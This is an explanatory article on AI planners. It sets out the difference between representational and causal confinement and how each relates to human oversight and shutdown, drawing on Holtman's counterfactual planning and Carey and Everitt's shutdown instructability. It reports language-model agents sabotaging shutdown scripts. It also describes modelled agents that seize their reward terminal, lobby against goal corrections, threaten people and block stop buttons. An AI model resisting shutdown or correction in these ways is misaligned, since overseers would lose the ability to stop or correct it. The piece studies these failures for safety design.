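# Representational and causal confinement of AI planners

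## Planners, their models and the world in which plans are carried out

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that scores best in a planning model. This model is a formal description of states, actions and their effects, and the search takes place inside it. Planners produce delivery schedules, robot routes and chess moves. The chosen plan then goes to an executor, which may be a machine, a person or another AI system.

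A planner can lack access to something, such as its own shutdown switch, in two ways. Under representational confinement, the planning model contains nothing that stands for or tracks the switch. Under causal confinement, no plan the planner can issue changes the switch when an executor carries it out in the real world. A planner can have either property without the other. This distinction matters for oversight, meaning people's practical ability to observe, correct, interrupt or shut down a system, because some well-known reassurances about AI and shutdown are based only on what the model contains.

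### A planning problem in five lines

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave planning problems a form that symbolic planners still use. A state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The following example is a cut-down version of the office robot that Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use throughout their survey of the field:

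1. Start: the robot is in the hallway without coffee, and the user has asked for coffee.
2. Go(x, y): requires the robot at x; afterwards the robot is at y and no longer at x.
3. GetCoffee: requires the robot in the coffee room; afterwards the robot has coffee.
4. DeliverCoffee: requires the robot in the office with coffee; afterwards the robot has no coffee and the request is gone.
5. Goal: no outstanding request.

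With three rooms, this problem has twelve possible states. A simple planner starts from line 1, applies every action whose preconditions hold, and repeats this on the resulting states until one satisfies line 5. In the hallway only Go applies. The shortest plan has four steps: go to the coffee room, get coffee, go to the office, deliver. STRIPS searched more efficiently, by computing the differences between the current state and the goal and looking for actions to reduce them.

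Most symbolic planners now read such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which puts the available actions in a domain file and the particular start and goal in a problem file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists the assumptions of this classical kind of planning: only the planned actions change anything, every action has a predictable outcome, the state is fully observable, and everything happens in discrete steps.

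Real robots miss. In the version of Boutilier and colleagues, a move might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave the robot where it was, and a delivery has a 5% chance of ending in a spill. The problem then becomes a Markov decision process (MDP): each action leads to a probability distribution over next states, and a reward takes the place of the goal. Suppose that every step costs one point until the user has the coffee. A fixed list of actions no longer suffices, so the planner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy satisfies

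V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the best expected total reward from state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. In the coffee problem each move takes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts on average, and one delivery in twenty sends the robot back for another cup. The best policy therefore needs about 4.4 steps where the classical plan needed four. Its model score, the value that the planning model assigns to a plan, is −4.4.

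Classical planning is the special case in which all the probabilities are zero or one. An MDP can also include exogenous events, which are changes the planner does not choose. In the full office example, mail arrives, the laboratory gets messier, and a new coffee request comes up with probability 0.2 at each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state. Boutilier and colleagues add in a footnote that this property belongs to the model and "not to the system itself". The same caution applies to another assumption that planning relies on far more but that gets less notice.

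### The frame assumption

Line 2 of the example gives the effect of Go on the robot's location but has no entry for coffee. The four-step plan works only if the robot still has the coffee when it reaches the office, so it depends on the frame assumption that whatever an action's description does not mention stays unchanged.

Cordell Green's theorem-proving planner needed an explicit axiom for every relation that an action left unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* estimates that M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms, so a factory model with 200 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 200,000. Nilsson and Fikes later avoided these axioms by naming only the relations that an action affects and assuming that the others remain valid. They observed that most actions leave most relations unchanged, but they called the rule "our convention"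 and justified it by the search effort it saves.

A convention of this kind can be false of a particular robot in a particular corridor. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same movement in the same building twice. In the shorter description, the robot always keeps its coffee. In the longer one, a robot that leaves the hallway has a 0.3 chance of spilling the coffee, and if it loses the coffee while carrying mail, it has a 0.5 chance of losing the mail as well. A planner that works from the shorter description will return a plan that is optimal in its model but spills the coffee nearly a third of the time.

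The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a database that updates only the cup's location is now wrong. Logicians treat the frame assumption as a default that holds unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they have more or less solved the problem of stating that default compactly. That does not establish that the assumption is true in a given case, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor stressed. Some actions, such as detonating a bomb, change most properties of most things nearby. Fodor also argued that how much an action changes depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on or off changes every particle in the universe. The assumption that most things stay the same is reasonable only if someone has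 chosen suitable objects and predicates.

Unlike the spoon, most things have no entry in the database. The twelve states of the coffee problem differ only in the robot's room, its coffee and the user's request, so they cannot represent a wet floor or a propped-open fire door. The frame assumption produces no false statement about the door, because the model has no variable for it to hold constant, but the planner still compares plans as if the door made no difference. Such gaps are often deliberate, since every added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. Boutilier and colleagues note that analysts often hand-craft a model that leaves out features they consider irrelevant.

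### From search to execution

Nilsson and Fikes asked their readers to distinguish an operator, the formal description of an action, from its routine, the program that makes the robot move. Applying an operator during planning changes a data structure, and the robot doesn't change the room until it runs the routine.

When the search ends, the planner outputs a list of four action names with their parameters. The executor has to turn "Go(hallway, coffee room)" into a path, a speed and a force on the door handle. None of these were in the planning model, so the planner did not compare alternatives for them. A human executor fills in even more, since a person told to deliver coffee brings habits, shortcuts and preferences about whether to take the lift. If the planner outputs an MDP policy instead, the executor reads its sensors, works out which model state the readings correspond to, and performs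 the action that the policy assigns to that state. It can keep doing this for months with no further planning.

The planner, the planning model and the executor may well come from three suppliers. A flawless planner with an incomplete model returns the best plan for that model, and a careful executor carries it out faithfully. Neither can notice what the model's writer left out unless they have another source of information.

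### Who writes planning models

For decades, engineers and operations researchers wrote most planning models. They knew the site and could at least say why they had left out a feature. Learning systems now produce many of these models from data. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 400 works on models that predict the next state from the current state and an action. Its highest capability level covers systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns only the quantities that its search needs (rewards, values and likely good moves) and does not reconstruct the full observation. It can be hard to say what a learned model represents at all. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) observes that operational assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside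 such models.

More recently, language models have also been used to write planning files. An early system, LLM+P, used a language model to fill in the problem file while people supplied the domain file. *SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for aerial robots, treats the domain as the more fundamental challenge because its quality determines the quality of every plan made from it. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) presents a set of language-model agents that draft a PDDL domain from a description in ordinary language and then refine it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) contributes a benchmark that runs a planner on the generated files. This is a useful test of whether the files are well formed and the goal is reachable in the model, but it provides no evidence about things in the world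 for which the files have no predicate.

A current example comes from Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The setting is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of abstract turn-based games whose rules and objectives the player has to discover. In the most elaborate of four variants, a coding agent writes a Python program that simulates the game, replays its past actions in the program and revises the code until the predictions match the recorded observations exactly. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, this variant completed every level of the 25 public games in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. (At the highest effort setting, an agent that only had to keep a written description of the rules also completed every level, so the executable model was not strictly necessary.)

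Rodionov notes that replay can establish only that a model agrees with the transitions the agent has already seen, not that it is correct about states the agent has not visited. The workspace also contained a small executor that predicts the next observation, performs one action and drops the rest of the plan if the actual observation differs from the prediction. In these games the executor compares the whole observation. In a chemical plant, a similar executor could compare only the readings that the model predicts, so it would continue the plan even if everything else drifted.

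### The chess program and the off switch

The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* that "no chess engine will resist being switched off", even if it is about to deliver mate. He is right about chess engines, and the reason isn't only that they lack intelligence.

A planner ranks plans by the scores its model gives them. In chess, the score depends on the position on the board and the rules for continuing from it, and neither includes whether the computer has power. Two lines of play that pass through the same positions therefore receive the same score whether or not the computer stays on, so no move can score higher because it keeps the machine running. A faster computer does not change this, because it only searches more chess positions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a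 blog post from a research project in Utrecht, states without qualification that the program's goals have meaning only within the search space that people defined for it, so a strategy outside that space is "impossible by definition".

The post was a reply to Steve Omohundro, who maintains the opposite. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicts that a chess robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, unless its designers take great care. But he defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to achieve its goal, and he has in mind a machine that can reason about its own hardware. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), includes the premise that "being turned off means that you play no chess". A planner can use that premise only if it is in the planning model, and an ordinary chess program cannot represent it. *Big-picture strategic awareness*,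 on Arbital, a reference site that takes the danger seriously, likewise predicts that a system will begin to reason against shutdown only once it represents that it runs on a computer which people can shut down. The two camps therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, although they still dispute whether chess is any guide to more ambitious systems.

The argument covers planners that search a formal model. It does not cover language-model agents. A reader replying to Boudry on Human Progress cited experiments by Palisade Research in which some of these agents sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

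Even for formal planners, there is a second condition, which often goes unmentioned because chess satisfies it so easily. Thornley (2024) includes it in *The shutdown problem*, calling MuZero "shutdownable" because it does not know that people could shut it down and because it cannot prevent them from doing so. The argument about scores supports only the claim about knowledge. Whether MuZero can prevent a shutdown depends on its surroundings. It cannot, because its outputs are moves in a game and nobody has connected those moves to anything that could reach a switch.

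The argument about scores still holds if the executor works in a plant, a computer network or an economy, as long as nothing in the planning model represents or tracks shutdown. No plan scores higher because it keeps the planner running. But the plan's effects are no longer limited to a game board. It may reroute traffic over the link that the operators use to log in, or allocate the electricity that their control room runs on to something else. A plan could therefore interfere with shutdown even though the planner's model contains no off switch.

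## Two kinds of confinement and how to define them

An AI planner might set production levels at a chemical plant where operators rely on an alarm line from the plant floor to the control room when deciding whether to stop the machinery. The oversight variable O is 1 if the alarm line works after a plan has run and 0 if it doesn't. Representational confinement concerns how O relates to the variables in the planning model, and causal confinement concerns how O depends on the plan.

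### Labels and information

In the weak version of representational confinement, the planning model has no variable labelled as the alarm line. An engineer can easily check this by looking through the predicates in the PDDL domain file for one that refers to the line.

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms know that information can remain in data after its label is removed. For example, deleting the gender column from job applications does not remove gender from the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of entries. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and adds that it can have an effect even if nobody recognises it. In the experiments of *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness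 under Unawareness* (2023), classifiers could still predict gender or race after the researchers had removed the sensitive column and, in one dataset, the features highly correlated with it.

Planning models have proxies too. If technicians take the alarm line down every Sunday night, a clock in the model carries information about the line. Proxies that combine several variables are harder to spot. Suppose the line is live exactly when two switches are in opposite positions, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The two positions together determine whether the line is live, but an engineer who tests each switch separately will find no correlation with the line.

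In the strong version, no combination of the model's variables carries information about O. Let M stand for the values of all these variables together. For every plan π, M and O must be statistically independent when an executor carries out π:

P(M = m, O = o | do(π)) = P(M = m | do(π)) · P(O = o | do(π)) for all values m and o

In the theory of causal models, do(π) means that someone sets the plan to π whatever the circumstances. An equivalent condition is that M and O have zero mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition must hold the plan fixed, because otherwise knowing that a damaging plan had run would count as information about the alarm line, and the strong version would exclude damaging plans by definition.

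Checking this condition from data takes a great many observations. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many it takes to distinguish zero mutual information from at least some threshold δ. For two variables with a and c possible values, where a is at least as large as c, the number grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

min( a^(3/4) · c^(1/4) / δ , a^(2/3) · c^(1/3) / δ^(4/3) )

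A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n joint states. For 40 such variables, a two-valued O and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 60 billion observations, ignoring constant factors. An engineer who knows the plant's wiring may need far fewer, since the formula assumes no prior knowledge of the distribution. But no number of observations can establish that the information is exactly zero, because such a test may give either answer when the true value is between 0 and δ.

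One could instead calculate an upper bound on the information. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) compares several such bounds for learned representations. One always holds, but using it may make the representation less expressive. A tighter bound holds only if an adversary, a second model trained to recover the hidden attribute, is nearly optimal.

Learned planning models have no labels to read, so researchers inspect them with probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from the larger model's internal state. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a planning model learned from pixels, uses linear probes to test whether information is directly accessible and non-linear probes to test whether it is present but entangled with other information.

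Poor recovery of a variable by a probe is weak evidence of confinement. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simulated robot finger pushing objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. During contact, a linear probe recovered little of the drag from one model's internal state, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.12, against 0.41 for an estimator trained on the sensor data. The probe did better on free glides but still fell well short of the estimator. Yet as drag increased, the model's forecast glide distances shortened at 1.04 times the true rate, so its forecasts depended on drag nearly as they should. In another model, the probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the forecasts changed in the wrong direction as drag increased.

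A model's list of sensors is also a poor guide to what it represents. Tan and colleagues found that stiffness could be linearly decoded from a model that had to predict touch data without receiving it, but not from a model that received touch data without having to predict it.

A designer also cannot guarantee strong confinement by withholding training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a language model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities could then state that the city was Paris. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games without any checks. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for models with full training. Such knowledge can be patchy. A model that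 saw replies to check in its text but was never trained to predict them put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. These are language models rather than planners, but a planner with a learned model could acquire information about its operators in the same way.

### Effects in the world

Causal confinement holds if, for every plan π that the planner can issue and every value o,

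P(O = o | do(π)) = P(O = o | do(d))

where d is a stated default, such as the plant's usual manual schedule. The probabilities describe the real plant and include whatever the executor adds to the plan. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, likewise define a side effect as a change in the real world that the goal did not prescribe, because an inaccurate model may fail to predict it.

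The definition uses an intervention because records of past plans can be misleading. If the operators run high-output plans mostly on Sundays, when the technicians take the line out of service, high output will correlate with outages in the records even though no plan affects the line. The definition also covers plans that the planner would never choose with its present goal, since someone may later change the goal.

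A plan can have an effect even when the distributions are equal. Suppose that the line works only on even-numbered days by default, and a plan makes it work only on odd-numbered days instead. The line works about half the time either way, but the plan has changed its state every day. One can detect such effects by applying the definition separately to each set of circumstances, in this case each day.

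No real plan leaves the probabilities exactly equal, so the graded version allows a difference of at most ε:

max over π, max over A, of | P(O ∈ A | do(π)) − P(O ∈ A | do(d)) | ≤ ε

Here A ranges over all sets of values of O. For the alarm line, the inner maximum is the change in the probability that the line works. The definition is modeled on one in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), which measures an AI's impact as the largest difference between an outcome's probability with the AI switched on and its probability with the AI never switched on. The paper uses ordinary conditional probabilities but mentions a causal version as an alternative.

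Armstrong and Levinstein also explain why the variables must be coarse. At the level of particles, every action changes everything, so an AI could never have low impact. They would exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, which depends on whether the AI is on, but could include the whole county's. For the plant, O should record whether an alarm reaches the operators in time, not the exact voltage on the line.

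A small ε for each plan can still allow a large risk over many plans. If each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently disabling the line, the chance that the line is disabled within a thousand runs is 63%. A planner that works continuously therefore needs a limit on the total risk from the whole sequence of its plans.

### Choosing the default

A bad default can make a harmful plan look harmless. The simplest candidate is the state of the plant when the plan starts, but alarm batteries run down by themselves, and using that default would wrongly attribute this to the plan. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports a related problem with penalising a learning agent for departures from the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer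 from eating it, although this didn't help the agent reach its goal.

Comparing the plan with doing nothing avoids attributing natural wear to the plan. In a changeable environment, doing nothing can lead to many outcomes, so *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, compares distributions of outcomes. But inaction may be unsafe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driving system does nothing. Suppose the plant's planner also runs the cooling, and the alarm line fails without cooling. A plan that cuts the line then produces the same distribution of outcomes as doing nothing, so it is harmless under the definition.

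One can also compare each step of the plan with doing nothing at that step, but delayed effects are easy to miss. If an action puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact right after that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare projected futures as well as present states. A step that starts to drain the alarm line's backup battery would need the same comparison.

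For a plant, a sensible default is a procedure that people already use and have tested, run from the same starting point over the same period. The alarm line must work under it with high probability, because otherwise matching the default gives little assurance that the line will work. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a procedure can be slow and is not always feasible. The definition as written also counts improvements to the line, such as a second power supply, as changes. If only losses matter, it is enough to require that P(O = 1 | do(π)) be no more than ε below P(O = 1 | do(d)).

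### The alarm-line example

The smallest case where representational confinement holds but causal confinement fails has one starting state and two actions. In the planning model, the low setting produces 10 tonnes an hour and the high setting produces 12, and the model score is the output. The real plant has the same outputs, but the high setting also overloads a circuit and cuts power to the alarm line, which works under the default.

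The planner compares 10 with 12 and picks the high setting. In its model, the output and the state of the line are both constants for either setting, so neither carries information about the other. The model therefore satisfies even the strong version of representational confinement. But picking the high setting lowers the probability that the line works from 1 to 0, which is the largest possible violation of causal confinement under the graded version.

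If the low setting cuts the line instead, the planner still picks the high setting and the line stays intact. The planner's choice never depended on the alarm line, which is all that representational confinement guarantees. Causal confinement fails here too, because the planner could issue the low setting if its goal changed.

Conversely, a company might test a planner on a detailed simulation of the plant that includes the operators, the alarm line and the stop button. The planner finds that it scores best by locking the button, and the test program deletes the plan before anyone reads it. The planner's model includes oversight, but its plans don't affect the real oversight. This requires that nothing leaks out when the program deletes a plan, which computer security researchers have long studied as the confinement problem.

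| | No plan can change oversight | Some plan can change oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight absent from the planning model** | A chess engine that only displays its moves | The plant planner in the alarm-line example |
| **Oversight present in the planning model** | A planner in a plant simulator that deletes every plan unread | A chatbot that can open a new window after the user asks it to stop |

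*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a hypothetical future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The formal model of this chatbot includes the user's request to stop, which the chatbot can influence by shaping the conversation.

Existing language-model agents belong in the same cell if what they have read counts as part of their planning model. Experiments on them show that a planner that can represent and affect shutdown will not necessarily resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models bypassed the script and answered further questions in 88–95% of runs. All thirteen had the same information, but Thorstad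 reads most of the other models' results as evidence against widespread resistance. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

### What "oversight intact" could mean

A working alarm line is only one part of oversight, so O needs a fuller definition. Carey and Everitt model shutdown as a chain of events. The AI system acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown (H = 0 if so), the system responds, and it either shuts down (S = 0) or does not. U is the value of the result to the person, with 0 as the neutral level. They combine three conditions under the name shutdown instructability:

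- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so a request to shut down always succeeds.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the system down has an expected value of at least 0, so the system cannot escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution ensure that the outcome's expected value is not negative. Caution means that stopping is worth at least 0. If continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilance means that the person asks the system to stop, and obedience means that it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so it is also worth at least 0.

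A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which modifies an AI system's goal so that it accepts shutdown, covers obedience directly but leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. A system may shut down whenever it should without being obedient. For example, the chatbot could manipulate its user, work out what the user really wants and then do the opposite of what the user asks. Carey and Everitt show that this can produce the right shutdowns but fails a user who simply wants obedience. They also prove that being obedient and ensuring vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for a system to keep doing at least as well as shutdown when people change their minds in ways that do not undermine vigilance.

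Even shutdown instructability allows some loss of oversight. Suppose a fault occurs one night in ten, a normal night is worth 1, a night with an unattended fault is worth −5, and a stopped plant is worth 0. With a working alarm, the operator stops the plant on the nights with faults, for an average of 0.9. If a plan cuts the line, the operator can't tell which nights have faults, and continuing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. This is better than stopping, so an operator who never requests shutdown counts as vigilant. The stop button still works and stopping does no harm, so all three conditions hold even though the operator can no longer react to faults.

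For causal confinement, O should therefore have at least two components: whether warnings reach the operators, and whether the machinery would stop if they asked. The second needs the intervention do(H = 0), because otherwise a plan that kept anyone from ever asking would pass. S must also cover the executor, because switching off only the planner doesn't stop an executor that already has a policy it can follow for months. Carey and Everitt include an AI system's subagents in S for a similar reason. They add that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that a good shutdown would return control to people in an orderly way.

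Some definitions refer to what a system tries to do. In Thorstad's comparison, Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with a request, limits the requirement to stated circumstances and lets agents encourage their own shutdown. The plant planner satisfies both bans on "trying" because its model contains no shutdown request that it could try to prevent. It would still satisfy them if the high setting disabled the stop button, but it would then fail a definition based on behaviour and its consequences, like Carey and Everitt's.

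Carey and Everitt also say that obedience requires an agent to understand the concept of shutdown. Their model suggests an exception, since it allows for a command that overrides the agent's decision, as when someone pulls the plug. A planner with no concept of shutdown can satisfy obedience in this way, as long as none of its plans damages the plug.

### Proofs inside the planning model

Suppose a verifier proves that the high setting gives the best output in the planning model. Two plants could both fit this model exactly, even though the high setting leaves the alarm line alone in one and cuts the power in the other. Everything that follows from the model is true of both plants, so no proof from the model alone can establish which one the planner is running, even with more computing power or a better theorem prover.

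In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) illustrated the general point with a false alarm. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. A proof that the software was correct would not have helped, because such a proof relates a program to a model, and the moon was not in the model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world.

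Current verification researchers acknowledge the same limit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that formal proofs cover every case within a model but are only as good as that model. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a way to prove that an AI agent's actions stay within set bounds. Its safety theorem applies to a formal state machine, not the running Python program, and leaves out timing, side channels and hardware behaviour.

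An engineer who adds a variable for the alarm line can state the right theorem, but the theorem may be false of the real plant. Klassen and colleagues distinguish a model that lacks the vocabulary for a side effect from one whose dynamics wrongly make the effect impossible. If the engineer adds "alarm line powered" to the model but doesn't know about the overloaded circuit, none of the model's action descriptions will mention the line. By the frame assumption, the line stays powered under every plan. A verifier can prove this in the model, but the high setting will still cut the power in the real plant.

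## Planners designed so that shutdown has no place in their model

The plant planner's model contains no alarm line because nobody put one in. Some researchers would leave shutdown out of a planning model on purpose, to remove the planner's reason for preventing it. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents the most detailed design of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, refers to hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving, but Holtman notes that engineers could build his agents by modifying existing systems that learn a model and use it to plan.

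### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The learning world is the setting in which the agent acts and records what happens. The planning world is the planning model, which the agent's software builds afresh at every time step. One step goes like this:

1. The agent observes the current state and adds it to its record.
2. A learning system turns the record into a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
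3. The software builds a planning world that starts in the current state, follows these predictions and contains a reward function.
4. The planner finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world.
5. The agent takes the action that this policy assigns to the current state, but takes it in the learning world.

If the planning world is as accurate as the learning system can make it, the agent is a factual planner. In a counterfactual planner, the designer deliberately makes the planning world wrong in some respect.

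In the learning world, pressing an emergency stop button puts the agent into a stop mode, in which it does nothing from then on. The planning world has no stop mode. The planner may correctly predict that someone will press the button in an hour, but in its model the agent carries on working afterwards, so blocking access to the button would take effort and add nothing to the score. Holtman also leaves two automatic stops out of the planning world. One acts after a fixed running time, and the other when the agent's expected score exceeds a set limit, which may mean that the agent has suddenly become much more powerful.

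### An agent that seizes its own terminal

People may want to correct an agent's goal rather than stop the agent. Holtman imagines owners who want to maximise human happiness and start with a reward function that counts smiling people. When the agent finds a loophole, they use an input terminal to upload a new function that counts only smiling people who are not on smile-inducing drugs.

A factual planner with such a terminal is dangerous. Suppose that the terminal currently holds a function that pays one point per paperclip, and that the agent has two possible actions. The first makes 10 paperclips and leaves the terminal alone, so the next step also brings at most 10 points. The second makes no paperclips, but uploads a function that pays 10^10000 points per step whatever happens. Over two steps, the expected rewards are

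making paperclips: at most 10 + γ · 10
seizing the terminal: 0 + γ · 10^10000

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent seizes the terminal. If people try to stop it and the planner gives the agent only a 1% chance of winning the fight, the second number is still vastly larger, so the agent starts the fight.

Holtman removes this incentive by redrawing a few arrows. In the factual planning world, the terminal's signal is I₀ now, I₁ at the next step, and so on. An arrow runs from each signal to the reward at the same step. Holtman reroutes these arrows so that every reward depends on I₀, and deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's actions. The planner can still predict that seizing the terminal would change I₁, but it now uses the paperclip function to value the next step whether or not the agent seizes the terminal. The next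 step's reward is therefore the same for both actions. In the first step, making paperclips earns 10 points and seizing the terminal earns 0, so the agent makes paperclips.

People can still upload a new function through the real terminal. It becomes I₀ in the next planning world, and the agent starts pursuing the new goal without having planned for or against the change.

### Indifference and the path to value

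Holtman calls the agent indifferent to the later signals and gives a definition. Let U(p) be the expected reward in a planning world p, and let X be one of its variables. Replace whatever determines X with an arbitrary rule D, and call the result p[X ← D]. The planner is indifferent to X if

U(p) = U(p[X ← D]) for every rule D

This is a weaker requirement than representational confinement. The planning world can include the button, the terminal and the people who use them, and a probe might recover a good deal from it about an impending shutdown. The earlier argument about chess engines still applies, because it requires only that shutdown not affect any plan's score.

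A designer can often establish indifference from the diagram alone. A variable is on a path to value if one can follow the arrows from a decision, through the variable, to a reward. If a decision can affect a variable but the variable is on no path to value, the planner is indifferent to that variable. Holtman's method for creating this indifference is to find every path to value through the variable and cut or reroute it. Deleting all the rewards always works but makes the agent useless, so the aim is to cut as little as possible.

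The proofs behind this criterion come from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They suppose that an agent could choose a decision d solely for its effect on X, while everything else followed from the optimal decision. If that choice makes a difference to the expected reward, so that

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path runs from the decision through X to a reward. (The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy.) In their example, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may gain by making the user's opinions more extreme. The path disappears if the designer instead rewards the clicks that a separate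 model of the original user predicts.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and the designer has to know the causal relationships to draw the diagram. More importantly for oversight, the definition of a control incentive covers only control of X as a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may affect X in the same way even though X has no influence on reward, and that there is no control incentive in that case.

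The alarm line fits this description. The high setting cuts its power, but the line does not affect output, so it is not on any path to value. In Holtman's design, better predictions would not protect the line. Even if the planning world included the overloaded circuit and the dead alarm line, the planner would still choose 12 tonnes over 10.

### Other reasons to interfere

Rerouting the arrows makes the planner indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the terminal is also a physical object. Its atoms belong to the rest of the modelled environment, which still has a path to value. Holtman notes that the agent could use the terminal for spare parts for its paperclip machinery or melt it down to make more paperclips. This is one case of a more general problem with resources. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of parts and scrap closer by, so that dismantling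 the terminal is never the easiest option. This solution depends on whether the learning system detects the easier supply.

People are also part of the modelled environment, and they can be obstacles or helpers. The planner might find that it can make more paperclips by threatening to kill people unless they help. If the planning world represents their psychology well, the planner will predict that the threat works better once they cannot reach the stop button. It would then block access to the button, even though it loses nothing in the model by being stopped. Holtman answers that the planner gains nothing from this if it predicts that people will always reach the button before it can block them, but he does not assume that they always will.

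The modelled people have a terminal that doesn't work, which creates a stranger problem. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) simulated an earlier version of the agent, which he later described as behaving identically to the later one. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Its first reward function values a petrol car at 2 points and an electric car at 1. After the sixth step, people worried about global warming upload a function that values a petrol car at −2. At each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the upload by L steps. The agent never lobbied with the safeguard, but without it lobbied at every non-zero value of L that Holtman tried.

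Holtman then gave the people a second response. If the factory keeps making petrol cars for three steps after they upload the new function, they conclude that it is faulty and wreck its petrol-car equipment. The real terminal works, so the real people have no reason to attack. In the agent's plans, however, the upload doesn't change the agent's goal, so the modelled people do attack, and losing the equipment lowers the score. Delaying the upload delays the attack, so for values of L from 0.4 to 0.8, the real agent lobbied against an upload that it would have obeyed at once.

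The lobbying disappeared again at L = 1 and above. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard worked better for the most powerful agents, but a few settings in a toy world are weak evidence about powerful agents in general. The mechanism also complicates the obvious remedy of editing the planning world to give the modelled people better weapons, so that the agent is less willing to fight them. Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the rerouted terminal more dangerous.

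Even without any conflict, the agent plans as if its present goal will last forever. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps awarding subsidies under a failed policy until the policy changes. In one simulation, the agent stopped production just before the upload to build extra petrol-car equipment that it never used. In another, its electric-car equipment would break down at step 10 unless it was maintained at step 3. The agent skipped the maintenance, so although it accepted the new goal at the upload, it soon lost the means to carry it out. Adding a penalty to the first reward function solved the problem, but someone had to anticipate the need.

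### Agents that ignore corrections and interruptions

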